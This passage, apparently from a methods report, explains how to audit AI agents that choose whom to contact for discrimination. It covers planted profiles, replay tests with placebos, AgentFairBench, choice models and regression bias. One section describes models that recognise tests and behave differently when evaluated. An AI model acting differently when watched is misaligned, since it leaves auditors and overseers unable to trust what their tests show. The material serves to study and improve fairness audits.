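The main limitation of these tests for an agent that chooses its own recipients is that the tester contacts the agent first. Suppose the lender's agent also answers borrowers who write in to ask for a fee waiver. An auditor sends it hundreds of matched requests and finds that it grants 60 per cent of those from each group. The agent passes, even though in case 1 it gave unrequested waivers to 15 per cent of group A and 5 per cent of group B. The test missed this disparity because it measured only how the agent responds to people who write in,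 not whom it approaches.

Recruitment has the same gap. In active sourcing, recruiters search for suitable people and contact them, whether or not they are looking for a job. Kroll, Veit and Ziegler (2021), in *The Discriminatory Potential of Modern Recruitment Trends*, argue that correspondence experiments work only for ordinary applications and can't test active sourcing. People whom a recruiter passes over don't know it, so they can't complain. German works councils can challenge a shortlist they suspect is discriminatory, but they may see only the few names an outside recruiter puts forward.

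The researchers interviewed eight recruiters in Germany in 2017. The recruiters often restricted searches to one area to keep the results manageable, although they knew this could exclude equally qualified people. Almost all said that a client had at some point stated a preference about characteristics such as sex, age or origin. Some acted on preferences the client had never expressed. One recruiter, while recruiting for companies in a part of eastern Germany with few immigrants, left out some very good candidates, assuming the client would reject them. An AI agent could make similar guesses about what its operator wants, and a test that began with an application wouldn't reveal them.

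Kroll and colleagues then looked for a pattern in a national survey. Among 3,949 employees who were thinking of changing jobs, the odds of having been approached by another company were 45 per cent lower for women than for men. A German-born woman under 50 at a typical company had about an 18 per cent chance of having been approached, compared with about 28 per cent for a man of the same description. The odds were also lower for employees over 50 and for those born in southern or eastern Europe, but higher for people with both German and foreign citizenship. The gap between women and men remained after the researchers controlled for income, education and number of children.

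This is weaker evidence of discrimination than a randomized experiment would provide. The survey lacked suitable data on occupations, and women are scarce in fields such as engineering and IT, where recruiters search most actively. The researchers accept that they can't separate discrimination from differences in qualifications. The survey also asked only people considering a move, although recruiters approach others too.

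### Planting profiles where recruiters search

Correspondence experiments can study some active sourcing, because researchers can post fictitious résumés where recruiters search. Blommaert, Coenders and van Tubergen (2014), in *Discrimination of Arabic-Named Applicants in the Netherlands*, posted 636 of them in two online databases that employers use. Employers saw a short profile first and could then open the full résumé and contact the person. They opened résumés with Arabic names less often.

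Opening a résumé is much closer to selection than replying to an application is. The experiment also shows that assigning names at random can replace a record of the choice set. The researchers didn't need to know who had searched or how many profiles each employer had passed over. Profiles with Dutch and Arabic names were equally likely to appear in a search, as long as the database's software ignored names. If the software ranked Arabic names lower, the gap would combine its bias with the employers'.

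Researchers can test that software separately. For *Examining potential gender bias in automated-job alerts in the Spanish market*, Martínez, Vinas and Matute (2021) created four male and four female profiles on InfoJobs, a large Spanish job site, and hid them from employers. Among the 3,438 job offers that the site's algorithm sent over 24 days, they found no significant difference between men and women in the type of occupation, the salary or the share of permanent contracts. But the site sent each profile at most 18 offers a day, and nearly all received close to that maximum, so the number of offers could hardly differ. In the terms used for agents, the experiment could detect an assignment disparity but not a selection disparity. Eight profiles is also a very small sample, because offers sent to the same profile are not independent tests.

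Another experiment falls between the two approaches, because employers had to look for the applicant's apparent origin but the applicant still made the first contact. Manant, Pajak and Soulié (2017), in *Can Social Media Lead to Labor Market Discrimination?*, sent more than 800 applications in France from two fictitious people whose apparent origins differed only on their Facebook profiles. The 37 per cent gap between them suggests that employers were looking applicants up.

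An auditor could plant profiles for an AI recruiting agent in the same way, but would often need many. If the agent contacts 1.0 per cent of suitable people in group A and 0.5 per cent in group B, the auditor needs about 4,700 profiles in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That many fictitious people could change the pool being tested and take contacts away from real candidates. Also, if both profiles in a pair appear in the same search, an agent that needs only one person will choose at most one of them, so a slight preference could look like complete exclusion.

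Some of these difficulties arise because outside researchers can't see the searches. Researchers who obtained a Swiss job platform's records of what recruiters saw and clicked could study whom recruiters selected without adding test candidates. An operator that has saved the list its agent saw can also change the names on a copy and run the agent again.

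## How can a paired test be run on an agent that picks its own recipients?

A replay test restores an agent to a saved state, changes only a group cue, and runs it again. A human recruiter can't be reset and might remember the first application when the second arrives, so correspondence experiments have to disguise each pair and can send only a few applications per job. A restored agent has no memory of the earlier run, so an auditor can give it the same case thousands of times.

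### Restoring the agent

A paired test can adapt *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for finding which of an agent's actions caused a task to fail. It repeats every recorded action up to the one of interest and checks that each response from the environment matches the record exactly. It then substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue. It also runs a placebo, which restores the agent in the same way but repeats the original action. In a discrimination audit, the auditor would change a name instead of an action, and the placebo would be a rerun with the original name.

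The placebo matters because agents don't always make the same choice twice. Suppose the lender's agent has a 30 per cent chance of contacting a certain kind of borrower, whatever their name. An auditor picks 100 such borrowers whom the agent contacted, gives them names typical of group B, and reruns the decisions. The agent contacts about 30 of them. The new names seem to have stopped the agent from contacting the other 70, but rerunning it with the original names would also have produced about 30 contacts.

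Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it always pick the most likely next word, doesn't guarantee that identical requests will produce the same action. Morla and colleagues sent an open model three identical requests at that setting and got two different actions. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) goes further by recording the random draws behind each word and reusing them with an edited prompt. This requires control over how the model generates text, which companies that sell access to models often don't provide, so most auditors will have to run each version several times.

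Long tasks add another difficulty, because paired runs can diverge for reasons unrelated to the name. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reran web-browsing agents after removing the option they had originally chosen. At the next step, the agents chose the same action as in the original run only 28 per cent of the time, and the pages reached in the two runs shared about half their words. Changing a name is a smaller disturbance than removing an option, but the auditor should still compare the first choice after the change, or the final outcomes of many runs, instead of matching the runs step by step.

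An auditor can change the cue in four ways, which test different stages of selection:

| Design | What the auditor does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| One recipient | Changes the cue in a single file | How the agent treats someone already in front of it |
| List | Swaps cues between two candidates and shuffles the order | Whom the agent selects from a choice set |
| Hidden cues | Removes the cues from everything the agent reads | How far a real disparity depends on those cues |
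| Decoys | Adds fictitious recipients to the pool | Who enters the choice set, and whom the agent then selects |

### One recipient with the cue changed

In the simplest design, the auditor gives the agent one file and asks for a decision. This can reveal an assignment disparity, such as waivers for group A and reminders for group B. It also tests selection if the agent considers people one at a time.

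Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 models, using 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants for each. The applicants in a pair differed only in name, and the model answered yes or no on whether to give each one a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points, approving only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The other 13 models, all released in 2024 or later, showed either no significant gap or a preference for Black names of up to 3.0 points.

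These prompts contained little besides a job title, a company name and a short profile. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such bare tests can be misleading. They told models in four different ways not to discriminate, and the models showed almost no bias in a simple hiring test. They then kept these warnings and added details from a real company's careers page, such as its location and a description of its culture. Mistral Small's preference for interviewing Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

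Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. For the 10 per cent test, the researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with an older Claude model because Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone. Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models are no longer current, but the finding is a strong reason to test agents on their real prompts. The 10 per cent result is especially relevant because an agent that picks its own recipients usually picks a few people out of many.

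The result can also depend on which decision the auditor measures. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and gave them to five older models, each acting as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior one. In both roles, every model's average salary estimate was 1 to 3 per cent higher for the male versions, but the jobs the models recommended differed much less by sex.

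The male and female versions also used different adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers used the same wording for both sexes in 300 of the résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing the senior recruiter. An auditor who changes several cues at once gets a more realistic test but can't tell which cue caused the difference.

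### AgentFairBench and the problem of comparing six groups

AgentFairBench, a benchmark by Morla and colleagues, applies the one-recipient design to hiring, lending and medical triage. Each matched set contains six copies of a profile, each with a name that suggests a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The researchers collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts included one that asked for a direct decision, one that asked the model to reason first, and one that asked it to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic.

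Each model gave a score as well as a decision, and the obvious measure of bias is the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores. Some of that gap is noise. To estimate the noise, an auditor might submit the same profile twice and see how much the scores differ. But six scores will usually be more spread out than two, even when the names have no effect. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the averages are

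gap between two scores = 1.128σ

gap between the highest and lowest of six scores = 2.534σ.

The second is about 2.25 times the first. An early draft of the benchmark made this comparison, got a ratio of about 2.4, and reported substantial disparity, almost all of which was an artefact. The corrected version uses repeated runs to estimate the gap expected among six scores that differ only by noise, then compares the six-group gap with that estimate.

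Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. Suppose an agent contacts 10 per cent of people at random. Two runs on the same person will disagree 18 per cent of the time. If the auditor tries six names, at least one result will differ from the others 47 per cent of the time, even though the agent ignores names.

The benchmark also uses a permutation test to check whether the models consistently favour some groups over others. Within each matched set, the software randomly reassigns the six group labels to the six scores. It then averages the scores for each label across all the sets and records the gap between the highest and lowest averages. After 10,000 repetitions, it counts how many of these gaps are at least as large as the real one. Shuffling within sets keeps each candidate's six scores together, so differences between candidates can't be mistaken for differences between groups. The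 test has to use the group averages because shuffling labels never changes the highest and lowest scores within a set.

The researchers ran this test on 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt. After they corrected for the number of tests, four combinations, all in hiring, showed a significant difference between groups. Two of these used Claude Sonnet, one used Claude Fable and one used Llama. Names suggesting white men scored lowest in all four, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups was only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

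A significant result shows that the groups differ, but not which group is worst off. The better evidence for that is that white male names scored lowest overall in both the original 12 hiring profiles and the 12 that the researchers added later. If all six groups were equally likely to score lowest, white male names would do so in both sets one time in 36. But in a result for Claude Haiku that narrowly missed significance, names suggesting Black men scored lowest. The low scores for white male names agree with most other recent tests of hiring decisions, though the effect is small and needs replication.

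The benchmark found no significant differences in lending or triage. Those tests used only 12 profiles each, enough to detect a large effect about nine times in ten but a moderate one only about half the time. The researchers also say that every decision was a single call to a model. Even when the prompt let the model ask for more information, no tool ran and no information came back, so the benchmark doesn't test whom an agent would seek out.

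### Swapping cues on a list

To test whom an agent selects, an auditor has to give it several people to choose from. This complicates the comparison, because changing one person's name can also change everyone else's chances. If the agent has only one waiver to give and passes over a borrower because of their name, another borrower gets it.

A standard model of choice, the conditional logit, gives each candidate a positive weight w that reflects how attractive they are to the agent:

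chance of choosing candidate j = wⱼ ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

Suppose an agent picks one of ten equally suitable candidates, with chances proportional to their weights. Each candidate has a weight of 1, but a name typical of group B lowers it to 0.8. Giving one candidate a B name reduces their chance of being picked from 10 per cent to 0.8 ÷ 9.8, or 8.2 per cent, and each of the other nine rises to 10.2 per cent. The candidate has lost 1.8 points but is now 2.0 points behind the others. On a list of only two, the candidate falls from 50 to 44 per cent and the rival rises to 56, so the gap between them is twice the candidate's loss.

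The auditor should therefore treat the whole list as one test and swap names between two candidates, so that the number from each group stays the same. In one version, candidate 3 has a name from group A and candidate 7 has a name from group B. In the other version, they trade names. Over many lists, the auditor compares how often the agent chose the candidate with the group A name to how often it chose the one with the group B name. Each candidate appears under both names, so differences in their qualifications largely cancel out.

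In the example, the ratio between these two rates is 1.25 on a list of any length, while the gap in percentage points depends on the number of candidates, so the ratio is easier to compare across lists. In practice the ratio may vary, because a model's preference between two candidates can depend on who else is on the list. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding an inferior option changed which candidate a model preferred, and gender amplified the effect. The auditor should therefore use lists like the ones the agent receives in real use.

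The auditor also has to randomise the order in which options appear, as research on shopping agents shows. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products' positions, varied details such as price and rating, and fitted a conditional logit model to the choices made by Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

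All three models chose products in the top row more often, but they favoured different columns. Claude would choose a product in the bottom right corner an estimated 4.5 per cent of the time, and more than five times as often if the same product were second or third in the top row. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Position still affected their choices when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, so results from one version of a model may not apply to the next.

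Shuffling keeps an effect this large from hiding group bias or being mistaken for it. But it also removes any unfairness in the search tool's usual order, and that unfairness would affect real recipients. An auditor with a saved list should also run it in the original order and compare the two groups' selection rates.

The choice of candidates also affects the result, because an agent will probably choose an outstanding candidate under any name. In the conditional logit, a name that lowers a candidate's weight by a fifth reduces a 50 per cent chance of being chosen by 5.6 points but a 95 per cent chance by only 1.2. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, made their options close in quality for this reason. In their recruitment test, the best candidate met all three hiring criteria and the others met two. They tested whether irrelevant additions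 such as a false endorsement changed models' choices, not whether models discriminated by race or sex, but their way of building lists would work for both. An auditor who uses only close contests should also report how common they are in the agent's real work, because the average effect will be smaller if most choices are easy.

### Hiding the cues

The auditor can also rerun the agent on its real recipients with the cues removed, much as Lee did by leaving the group labels out of the prompt. In case 1 of the lending example, the agent contacted 150 of 500 A customers and 50 of 500 B customers. Suppose the auditor replaces every name with an account number and the agent then contacts 110 A customers and 90 B customers. The gap in contact rates falls from 20 percentage points to 4. Seeing the names added 16 points, and the remaining 4 come from something else in the files, which could be a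 proxy or a relevant difference between the customers.

An auditor who removes a cue, instead of swapping names, learns how much of an actual disparity depends on that cue for the mix of people the agent really deals with. But other details may still reveal a person's group. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from real teaching applications, the differences in selection rates between groups changed little. The remaining differences could reflect the applicants' qualifications or clues the researchers hadn't removed. Karvonen and Marks tested one such clue by adding a college alumni group to anonymous résumés. Several models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges over those linked to mostly white ones of broadly similar standing.

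Karvonen and Marks also hid race and sex inside the model. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. They averaged these numbers over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and treated the difference between the averages as the model's internal direction for race. They did the same for sex. While the model was reading a résumé, they moved its numbers to the midpoint along both directions. This usually reduced the hiring gaps to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. It also worked on the college clue, although they had found the directions using other texts. An auditor could run an agent with and without this change to estimate how much its choices depend on race, however the agent detects it. But this requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have.

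To test the search stage, an operator must hide the cues from both the search tool and the agent. It must also check the agent's memory for familiar names, which were enough to sustain favouritism in Chen's experiments.

### Planting decoys

None of these designs shows whom the agent would have found if it had searched differently. To test this, the auditor can add fictitious recipients, or decoys, to the pool and record which ones the search returns and which of those the agent selects. If the lender's agent never opens the accounts of decoys with B names but regularly opens those of matched decoys with A names, the disparity arises before any decision about waivers.

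Matched decoys reveal disparate treatment, but they hide disparate impact because matching removes the differences that cause it. For example, the earlier search missed most of group B because it returned only customers with an email address. Two decoys who differ only in name will either both have an email address or both lack one, so the search will treat them equally. To detect the email filter, the auditor would need decoys whose other details resemble those of typical customers in each group, or could count how many real customers the filter excludes.

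Decoys also raise ethical problems that the other designs mostly avoid. They take contacts away from real candidates, and in medical triage they could delay someone's care. Decoys on a public website deceive other users and probably break the site's rules.

An operator can avoid most of this by copying its database, planting the decoys in the copy, and blocking any messages or payments the agent tries to send. Live decoys are hard to justify when a copy would work. If the agent searches the open web, a copy may be impossible. The auditor should then use as few decoys as the test allows, remove them promptly, and let the agent make extra contacts to replace those that went to decoys.

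### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the agent selects 10 per cent of people with A names and 8 per cent of those with B names. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the auditor needs

runs per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92] ÷ (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The total is about 6,400 runs, and detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many.

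Pairing can considerably reduce the number of runs needed. If the agent almost always contacts some borrowers and almost never contacts others, two runs from the same saved state will usually agree, whatever the name. Suppose only the A version succeeds in 3 per cent of pairs and only the B version in 1 per cent. The difference is still 2 points, but about 780 pairs (1,560 runs) are now enough.

The 3,200 figure assumes independent runs, and many reruns of a few cases aren't independent. An auditor might take 100 saved states and run each one 32 times per group. But the effect of a name may vary from case to case, and 100 cases may not represent the rest. If the effect has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across cases, the average over 100 cases has a standard error of at least 1 point, half the difference the auditor is looking for, however often each case is repeated. For a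 fixed budget, adding cases is usually better than adding repeats, once there are enough repeats to measure the noise.

Some methods reduce the number of runs by choosing cases carefully. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) first has the audited model score a small sample of texts. It then trains two small models to roughly reproduce those scores, one with the largest gap between groups that still fits the scores and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two. The audited model next scores the texts on which the two small models disagree most, and the process repeats until the range is narrow enough.

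The researchers measured the gap between groups in how accurately a model ranked texts, on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking. To estimate this gap to within 0.02 for a deliberately biased detector of toxic comments, they needed 144 questions on average, compared with 5,956 when they sampled each group at random. For GPT-4.1 mini, which guessed people's occupations from their biographies, they needed 340 instead of 1,748. The reduction was smaller for rougher estimates. To get within 0.05 on the biographies, they needed 148 questions instead of 212.

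This method needs a numerical score for each text and a correct answer to compare it with. An agent that chooses whom to contact often provides neither, so an auditor would have to adapt the method to measure selection rates. Training the small models also takes computing time. The saving would matter most for agents whose runs are slow and expensive, and hardly at all for single decisions, since 1,080 AgentFairBench calls to Claude Haiku cost about $2.20.

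### Histories that a saved state leaves out

A replay is only as accurate as the saved state it starts from. *RippleCP* (2026), which studies saved states for coding agents, stores the agent's files and uses a transcript to rebuild what the agent had seen. It doesn't capture running programs or open sessions with tools. A restored agent could therefore behave differently, for example because it is no longer logged in to a customer database. The placebo runs should reveal this if their choices clearly differ from those in the live log.

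Even with a complete record, a paired test can miss discrimination that built up over time. Suppose an agent has sent B customers fewer friendly messages for six months, and they have replied less often as a result. The agent now passes them over because they seem unresponsive. An auditor who changes the name on one of these accounts and reruns today's decision will find no effect, because the account keeps its poor response record. To capture the effect of the earlier discrimination, the auditor would have to start the replay six months earlier and simulate how each customer would have replied. The result would then depend heavily on the simulation.

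### Agents that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently from usual. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, points out that a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined had at least somewhat different internal representations of test prompts and ordinary prompts. This doesn't establish that they act on the difference.

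The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers, and found that the bias fell greatly when each prompt began with a note saying it was part of an evaluation. Without the note, most of the models gave little sign of suspecting a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. A model may notice a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour, so an auditor can't rely on such remarks to tell whether the test affected the results.

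Replays of real cases should be harder for the agent to recognise as tests than invented cases, because almost all of the text comes from its ordinary work. The changed name could still reveal the test. Models have probably read about famous hiring experiments, so an auditor should avoid the names used in them and choose names that are common in the operator's records. The auditor can also compare the placebo runs with the live log, separately for each group. If the agent contacted 30 per cent of A customers and 10 per cent of B customers in live use, but 20 per cent of each in the placebo runs, something about the test has changed its behaviour, and a finding of no bias would be weak evidence that it is unbiased in live use.

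## Can discrimination be found in ordinary logs without an experiment?

An auditor can find discrimination in ordinary logs if the logs record whom the agent could have chosen and what it could see about each person. The auditor compares how often the agent chose similar people from different groups. This needs no saved state, and the agent can't mistake it for a test because the decisions are real. But real people differ in many ways at once, so the result depends heavily on which differences the auditor adjusts for.

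### The Swiss recruitment platform

The best example involves human recruiters. Job-Room, the online platform of the Swiss public employment service, holds the profiles of more than 150,000 job seekers. A recruiter enters the criteria for a job and receives a list of suitable candidates, with some information about each. The recruiter can open a profile to read more, then click a button to get contact details.

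*Monitoring hiring discrimination through online recruitment platforms* (Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler, 2021) analysed anonymised records of this activity from March to December 2017. The records covered 452,729 searches by 43,352 recruiters (LSE, *Big data from online recruitment platforms show discrimination*, 2021). The searches returned 16.9 million profiles, of which recruiters opened 3.4 million (Swiss National Science Foundation, *How recruiters discriminate on employment websites*). The researchers compared candidates who appeared in the same search list, and used machine learning to control for all the relevant characteristics that recruiters could see.

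Recruiters were on average 6.5 per cent less likely to contact foreign candidates than similar Swiss ones. The gap ranged from 4 to 19 per cent depending on country of origin, and was especially large for immigrants from the Balkans, Africa, the Middle East and Asia. These are relative differences, so if recruiters contacted 10 per cent of Swiss candidates, a 19 per cent gap would mean they contacted 8.1 per cent of the other group. There was no gap between men and women overall, but recruiters were 7 per cent less likely to contact women in male-dominated occupations and 13 per cent less likely to contact men in female-dominated ones.

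The records also included how long recruiters spent on each profile, which a correspondence experiment can't measure. Recruiters spent almost as long on minority candidates as on others, so they probably weren't using ethnicity to screen people out quickly. But just before lunch and at the end of the working day, when they went through all profiles faster, the ethnic gap was up to 20 per cent larger. The researchers suggest that tired recruiters rely more on stereotypes.

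The study worked because the platform had recorded which candidates recruiters could choose from and what information appeared on the screen. Researchers could count the candidates whom recruiters passed over, and they knew nearly everything the recruiters knew about each one. In most studies of hiring or lending, the decision-maker has met the applicant or read a file that the researchers never see. An operator that saves the list of people and the text its agent received would give an auditor the same advantage.

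The records begin with the search list, so they can't reveal a disparity in who got onto it. The study also defined typically foreign candidates by name, nationality and language together, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered. For instance, a foreign nationality could make an employer worry about work permits when a foreign name alone would not. Management jobs were underrepresented, so the gaps may differ in the labour market as a whole.

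### A choice model

To test an agent that picks one recipient from a list, an auditor can use the conditional logit from the earlier list tests, and build each candidate's weight from their traits and group:

chance of choosing candidate j = exp(uⱼ) ÷ [exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + … + exp(uₙ)]

uⱼ = β × (trait of j) + γ × (1 if j is in group B, otherwise 0).

A real model would include many traits, each with its own β, and could include position on the list. The coefficient γ measures how group membership is related to the choice after the model accounts for those traits.

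Suppose the lender's agent has one waiver to give and three borrowers to choose from. It favours long-standing customers, with β = 0.1 per year, and disfavours group B, with γ = −0.4:

| Borrower | Group | Years as customer | u | exp(u) | Chance | Chance if γ were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 27% | 23% |
| 2 | A | 10 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 44% | 38% |
| 3 | B | 10 | 0.6 | 1.82 | 29% | 38% |

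Borrowers 2 and 3 differ only in group, but borrower 3's chance is about two-thirds of borrower 2's. The penalty cancels out the benefit of four years with the lender, so borrower 3 would need 14 years there to have the same chance as borrower 2.

An auditor has to estimate β and γ from the logs. Software finds the values that make the recorded choices most probable, first with γ in the model and then without it. If twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods (the logarithms of those probabilities) is above 3.84, group membership improves the fit by more than chance alone would in 95 per cent of cases.

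*Choosing to grow a graph* (Overgoor, Benson and Ugander, 2018) used this model to study how people form links in social networks, and several of its techniques suit agent logs. One is to add a term for whether the chooser and the candidate belong to the same group. A model with both this term and γ can distinguish agents that each favour their own group from agents that all favour the same group. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's single similarity score mixed these two patterns together. When lists are long, the auditor can also keep only the chosen candidate and a random sample of the others from each list. The estimates will be less precise but still right on average in large samples.

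The model assumes that the agent will choose someone, and it explains only whom. If the agent instead reviews accounts separately and can contact any number of people, the usual model is a logistic regression, which uses the same traits to predict whether the agent will contact each person.

### Actions between named parties over time

In a system of many agents, an auditor may also want to know who acts, when, and in response to what. Relational event models are designed for this. Boschi and Wit (2026), in *Introduction to Relational Event Modelling*, describe the data as a series of events, each with a sender, a receiver and a time. At any moment there is a risk set, which contains every pair that could interact. It is the equivalent of a choice set, but with pairs in place of recipients. Each pair has a rate:

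rate for sender s and receiver r = baseline rate × exp(β × past events + γ × group terms).

The chance that a particular pair produces the next event is that pair's rate divided by the sum of all the rates. If three pairs have rates of 2, 1 and 1 events a day, the first pair has a 50 per cent chance of producing the next event, and the average wait for an event from any pair is a quarter of a day. *Modelling Interaction Duration in Relational Event Models* (2026) describes both parts of this standard model, one for which pair acts next and one for the wait.

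The terms for past events matter because agents reply to one another. Suppose agents from vendor X send most of their tasks to each other. They may prefer their own vendor, or one of them may have sent a task early on and the others kept sending tasks in return. A model that counts earlier events in the opposite direction can help separate the two explanations.

Those counts start at zero when the log starts, even if the agents had already been working together for months. Boschi and Wit warn that this can make the early values wrong, so an auditor might use the first few weeks of a log only to build up the history. The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of agents, reaching 9,900 for 100 agents. A common solution is to compare each event with one randomly chosen pair that could have interacted at that moment but did not. *Reliability of relational event model estimates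 under sampling* (2019) explains how to fit such a model to 360 million events by sampling.

### Shuffling the group labels

An auditor can also test for a disparity without modelling how the agent chooses by applying AgentFairBench's permutation test to a log. The auditor keeps the agent's choices fixed and shuffles the group labels among real candidates.

For example, an agent might consider six equally suitable people, three from each group, and contact three, all from group A. There are 20 ways to assign three A labels to six people, and only one gives all three to the people contacted, so this result would have a 5 per cent chance if the agent ignored group. Under the same assumption, the chance of getting this result on two unrelated lists would be one in 400.

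The auditor should shuffle group labels only among people who would be interchangeable if the agent ignored group, such as borrowers on the same list with similar arrears. Shuffling across the whole log would make a difference in arrears look like discrimination. Anyone who appears on several lists must keep the same label on all of them within each shuffle. Otherwise, an agent that keeps choosing one reliable person in group A would seem to have favoured the group dozens of times.

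### Random networks as a baseline

Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) applied a similar idea to a whole network in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*. They studied Chirper.ai, a social media platform where every user is an AI agent. A person writes a short description of an agent, and the platform then runs it without further human control. The researchers analysed about 20,000 English-language agents and 824,505 follow ties from the year beginning in May 2023.

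Each week, GPT-4o mini scored the language in each agent's posts from 0 (most masculine) to 100 (most feminine). In a check on 1,000 Twitter users, the scores matched the user's recorded gender 84 per cent of the time. Many agents' scores varied considerably from week to week, so the "group" is a style of writing, not a fixed identity.

The researchers measured homophily as the correlation between each follower's score and the score of the agent it followed. To see how much correlation the network's shape alone could produce, they built two kinds of random network, 100 of each for every week. The first kind rewired the ties at random while preserving, as closely as possible, how many agents each agent followed and how many followed it. The second also preserved the relationship between how active followers were and how popular the accounts they chose were, then drew each agent's score at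 random from agents with the same numbers of ties. This is close to shuffling labels among equally popular agents. The correlation stayed near zero in both kinds of random network but was well above zero in the real one every week.

This doesn't establish that agents chose to follow similar accounts, because the agents could have become similar to those accounts after following them. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) raises the same question about agents on the platform that post similar content. Fadaei and colleagues used the dates of the ties to separate the two explanations.

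The test for selection was based on which unconnected pairs of agents formed a tie the following week. In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation in score reduced the odds of a new tie by 17.5 per cent. The effect then disappeared, and from week 17 to week 32 agents were slightly more likely to follow accounts that differed from them. A preference for similar accounts returned towards the end of the year.

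To test for influence, the researchers checked whether an agent's score moved towards the previous week's average among the accounts it followed. They found clear evidence of this only in weeks 33 to 48. Because two agents can influence each other at once, they also ran a version of the test using accounts two steps away in the network. In that version, a one standard deviation rise in the followed accounts' average raised the agent's score by 0.07 standard deviations in weeks 33 to 40 and by 0.25 in weeks 41 to 48.

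In week 30, agents' new choices slightly favored dissimilar accounts, but the network still showed strong homophily because the data recorded no unfollows and old ties remained. An auditor who examined only the network might have concluded that agents were still choosing similar accounts. Auditors should therefore test new actions separately from accumulated contacts, and use each recipient's group cue as it stood before the action. The timing matters for cues that contact can change, such as writing style, but matters little for race.

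### When limited opportunity looks like preference

The selection result could reflect what Chirper.ai offered agents rather than whom they preferred. At each decision, the platform offered an agent a small set of possible actions, usually drawn from recent activity, but the researchers' model treated every pair of active agents without a tie as a possible match. If the platform offered accounts with similar posts more often, agents that chose at random from the offers would seem to prefer similar accounts.

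Overgoor and colleagues measured how badly this kind of mistake can mislead. They simulated a network in which half the new ties went to random members and half to random friends of friends, so popularity had no effect on any choice. They then fitted a model that assumed everyone was always available and that some choices might reflect a preference for popular members. The model attributed 45 per cent of the ties to that preference. Popular members had received more ties only because they had more friends and so appeared more often among the friends of friends.

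*Mixed Logit Models and Network Formation* (2020) separates the process that creates a choice situation from the choice made within it. An auditor can do the same by fitting the model twice. The first fit includes only the people on the list the agent saw, and tests the agent's own choices. The second includes everyone who was suitable for the action, and measures the disparity that recipients face, including any part due to the search. In the earlier example of a query that returned only customers with an email address, there is no gap in the first fit and a gap of 20 percentage points in the second.

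### Too few controls and too many

The accuracy of the group coefficient γ depends on which traits the model includes. If the agent reads payment histories and the auditor's data leaves them out, γ will also reflect any difference in payment history between the groups. This omitted-variable bias can create a false gap or hide a real one. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, consider it typical because decision-makers nearly always know something the researchers don't.

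This is less of a problem for agents because the text they read can be saved, but the auditor still has to turn that text into variables. A note that a borrower has just lost their job could determine the agent's choice but be missing from the auditor's spreadsheet.

Controlling for every available trait can cause the opposite problem, included-variable bias. Suppose that in case 1 of the lending example, 300 A customers and 100 B customers had recently opened the lender's app, and the agent contacted half of the app users in each group and no one else. A model that controls for app use would show no gap. The calculation is the same as in the earlier example of customers in arrears, but there it was reasonable to control for arrears because the lender wanted to reach those customers. The auditor has to decide from the purpose of the action whether the trait is a good reason for the agent's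 choices or part of the problem.

Included-variable bias can even hide intentional discrimination. Jung and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which lenders refused mortgages to borrowers from minority neighbourhoods. An analysis that compared only borrowers from the same neighbourhood would find no racial gap, because the lenders discriminated by neighbourhood.

Their solution, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps. The auditor first uses all the available data to estimate how likely the action is to achieve its purpose for each person. The auditor then compares how often people from different groups receive the action when their estimates are the same. Finally, the auditor calculates how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

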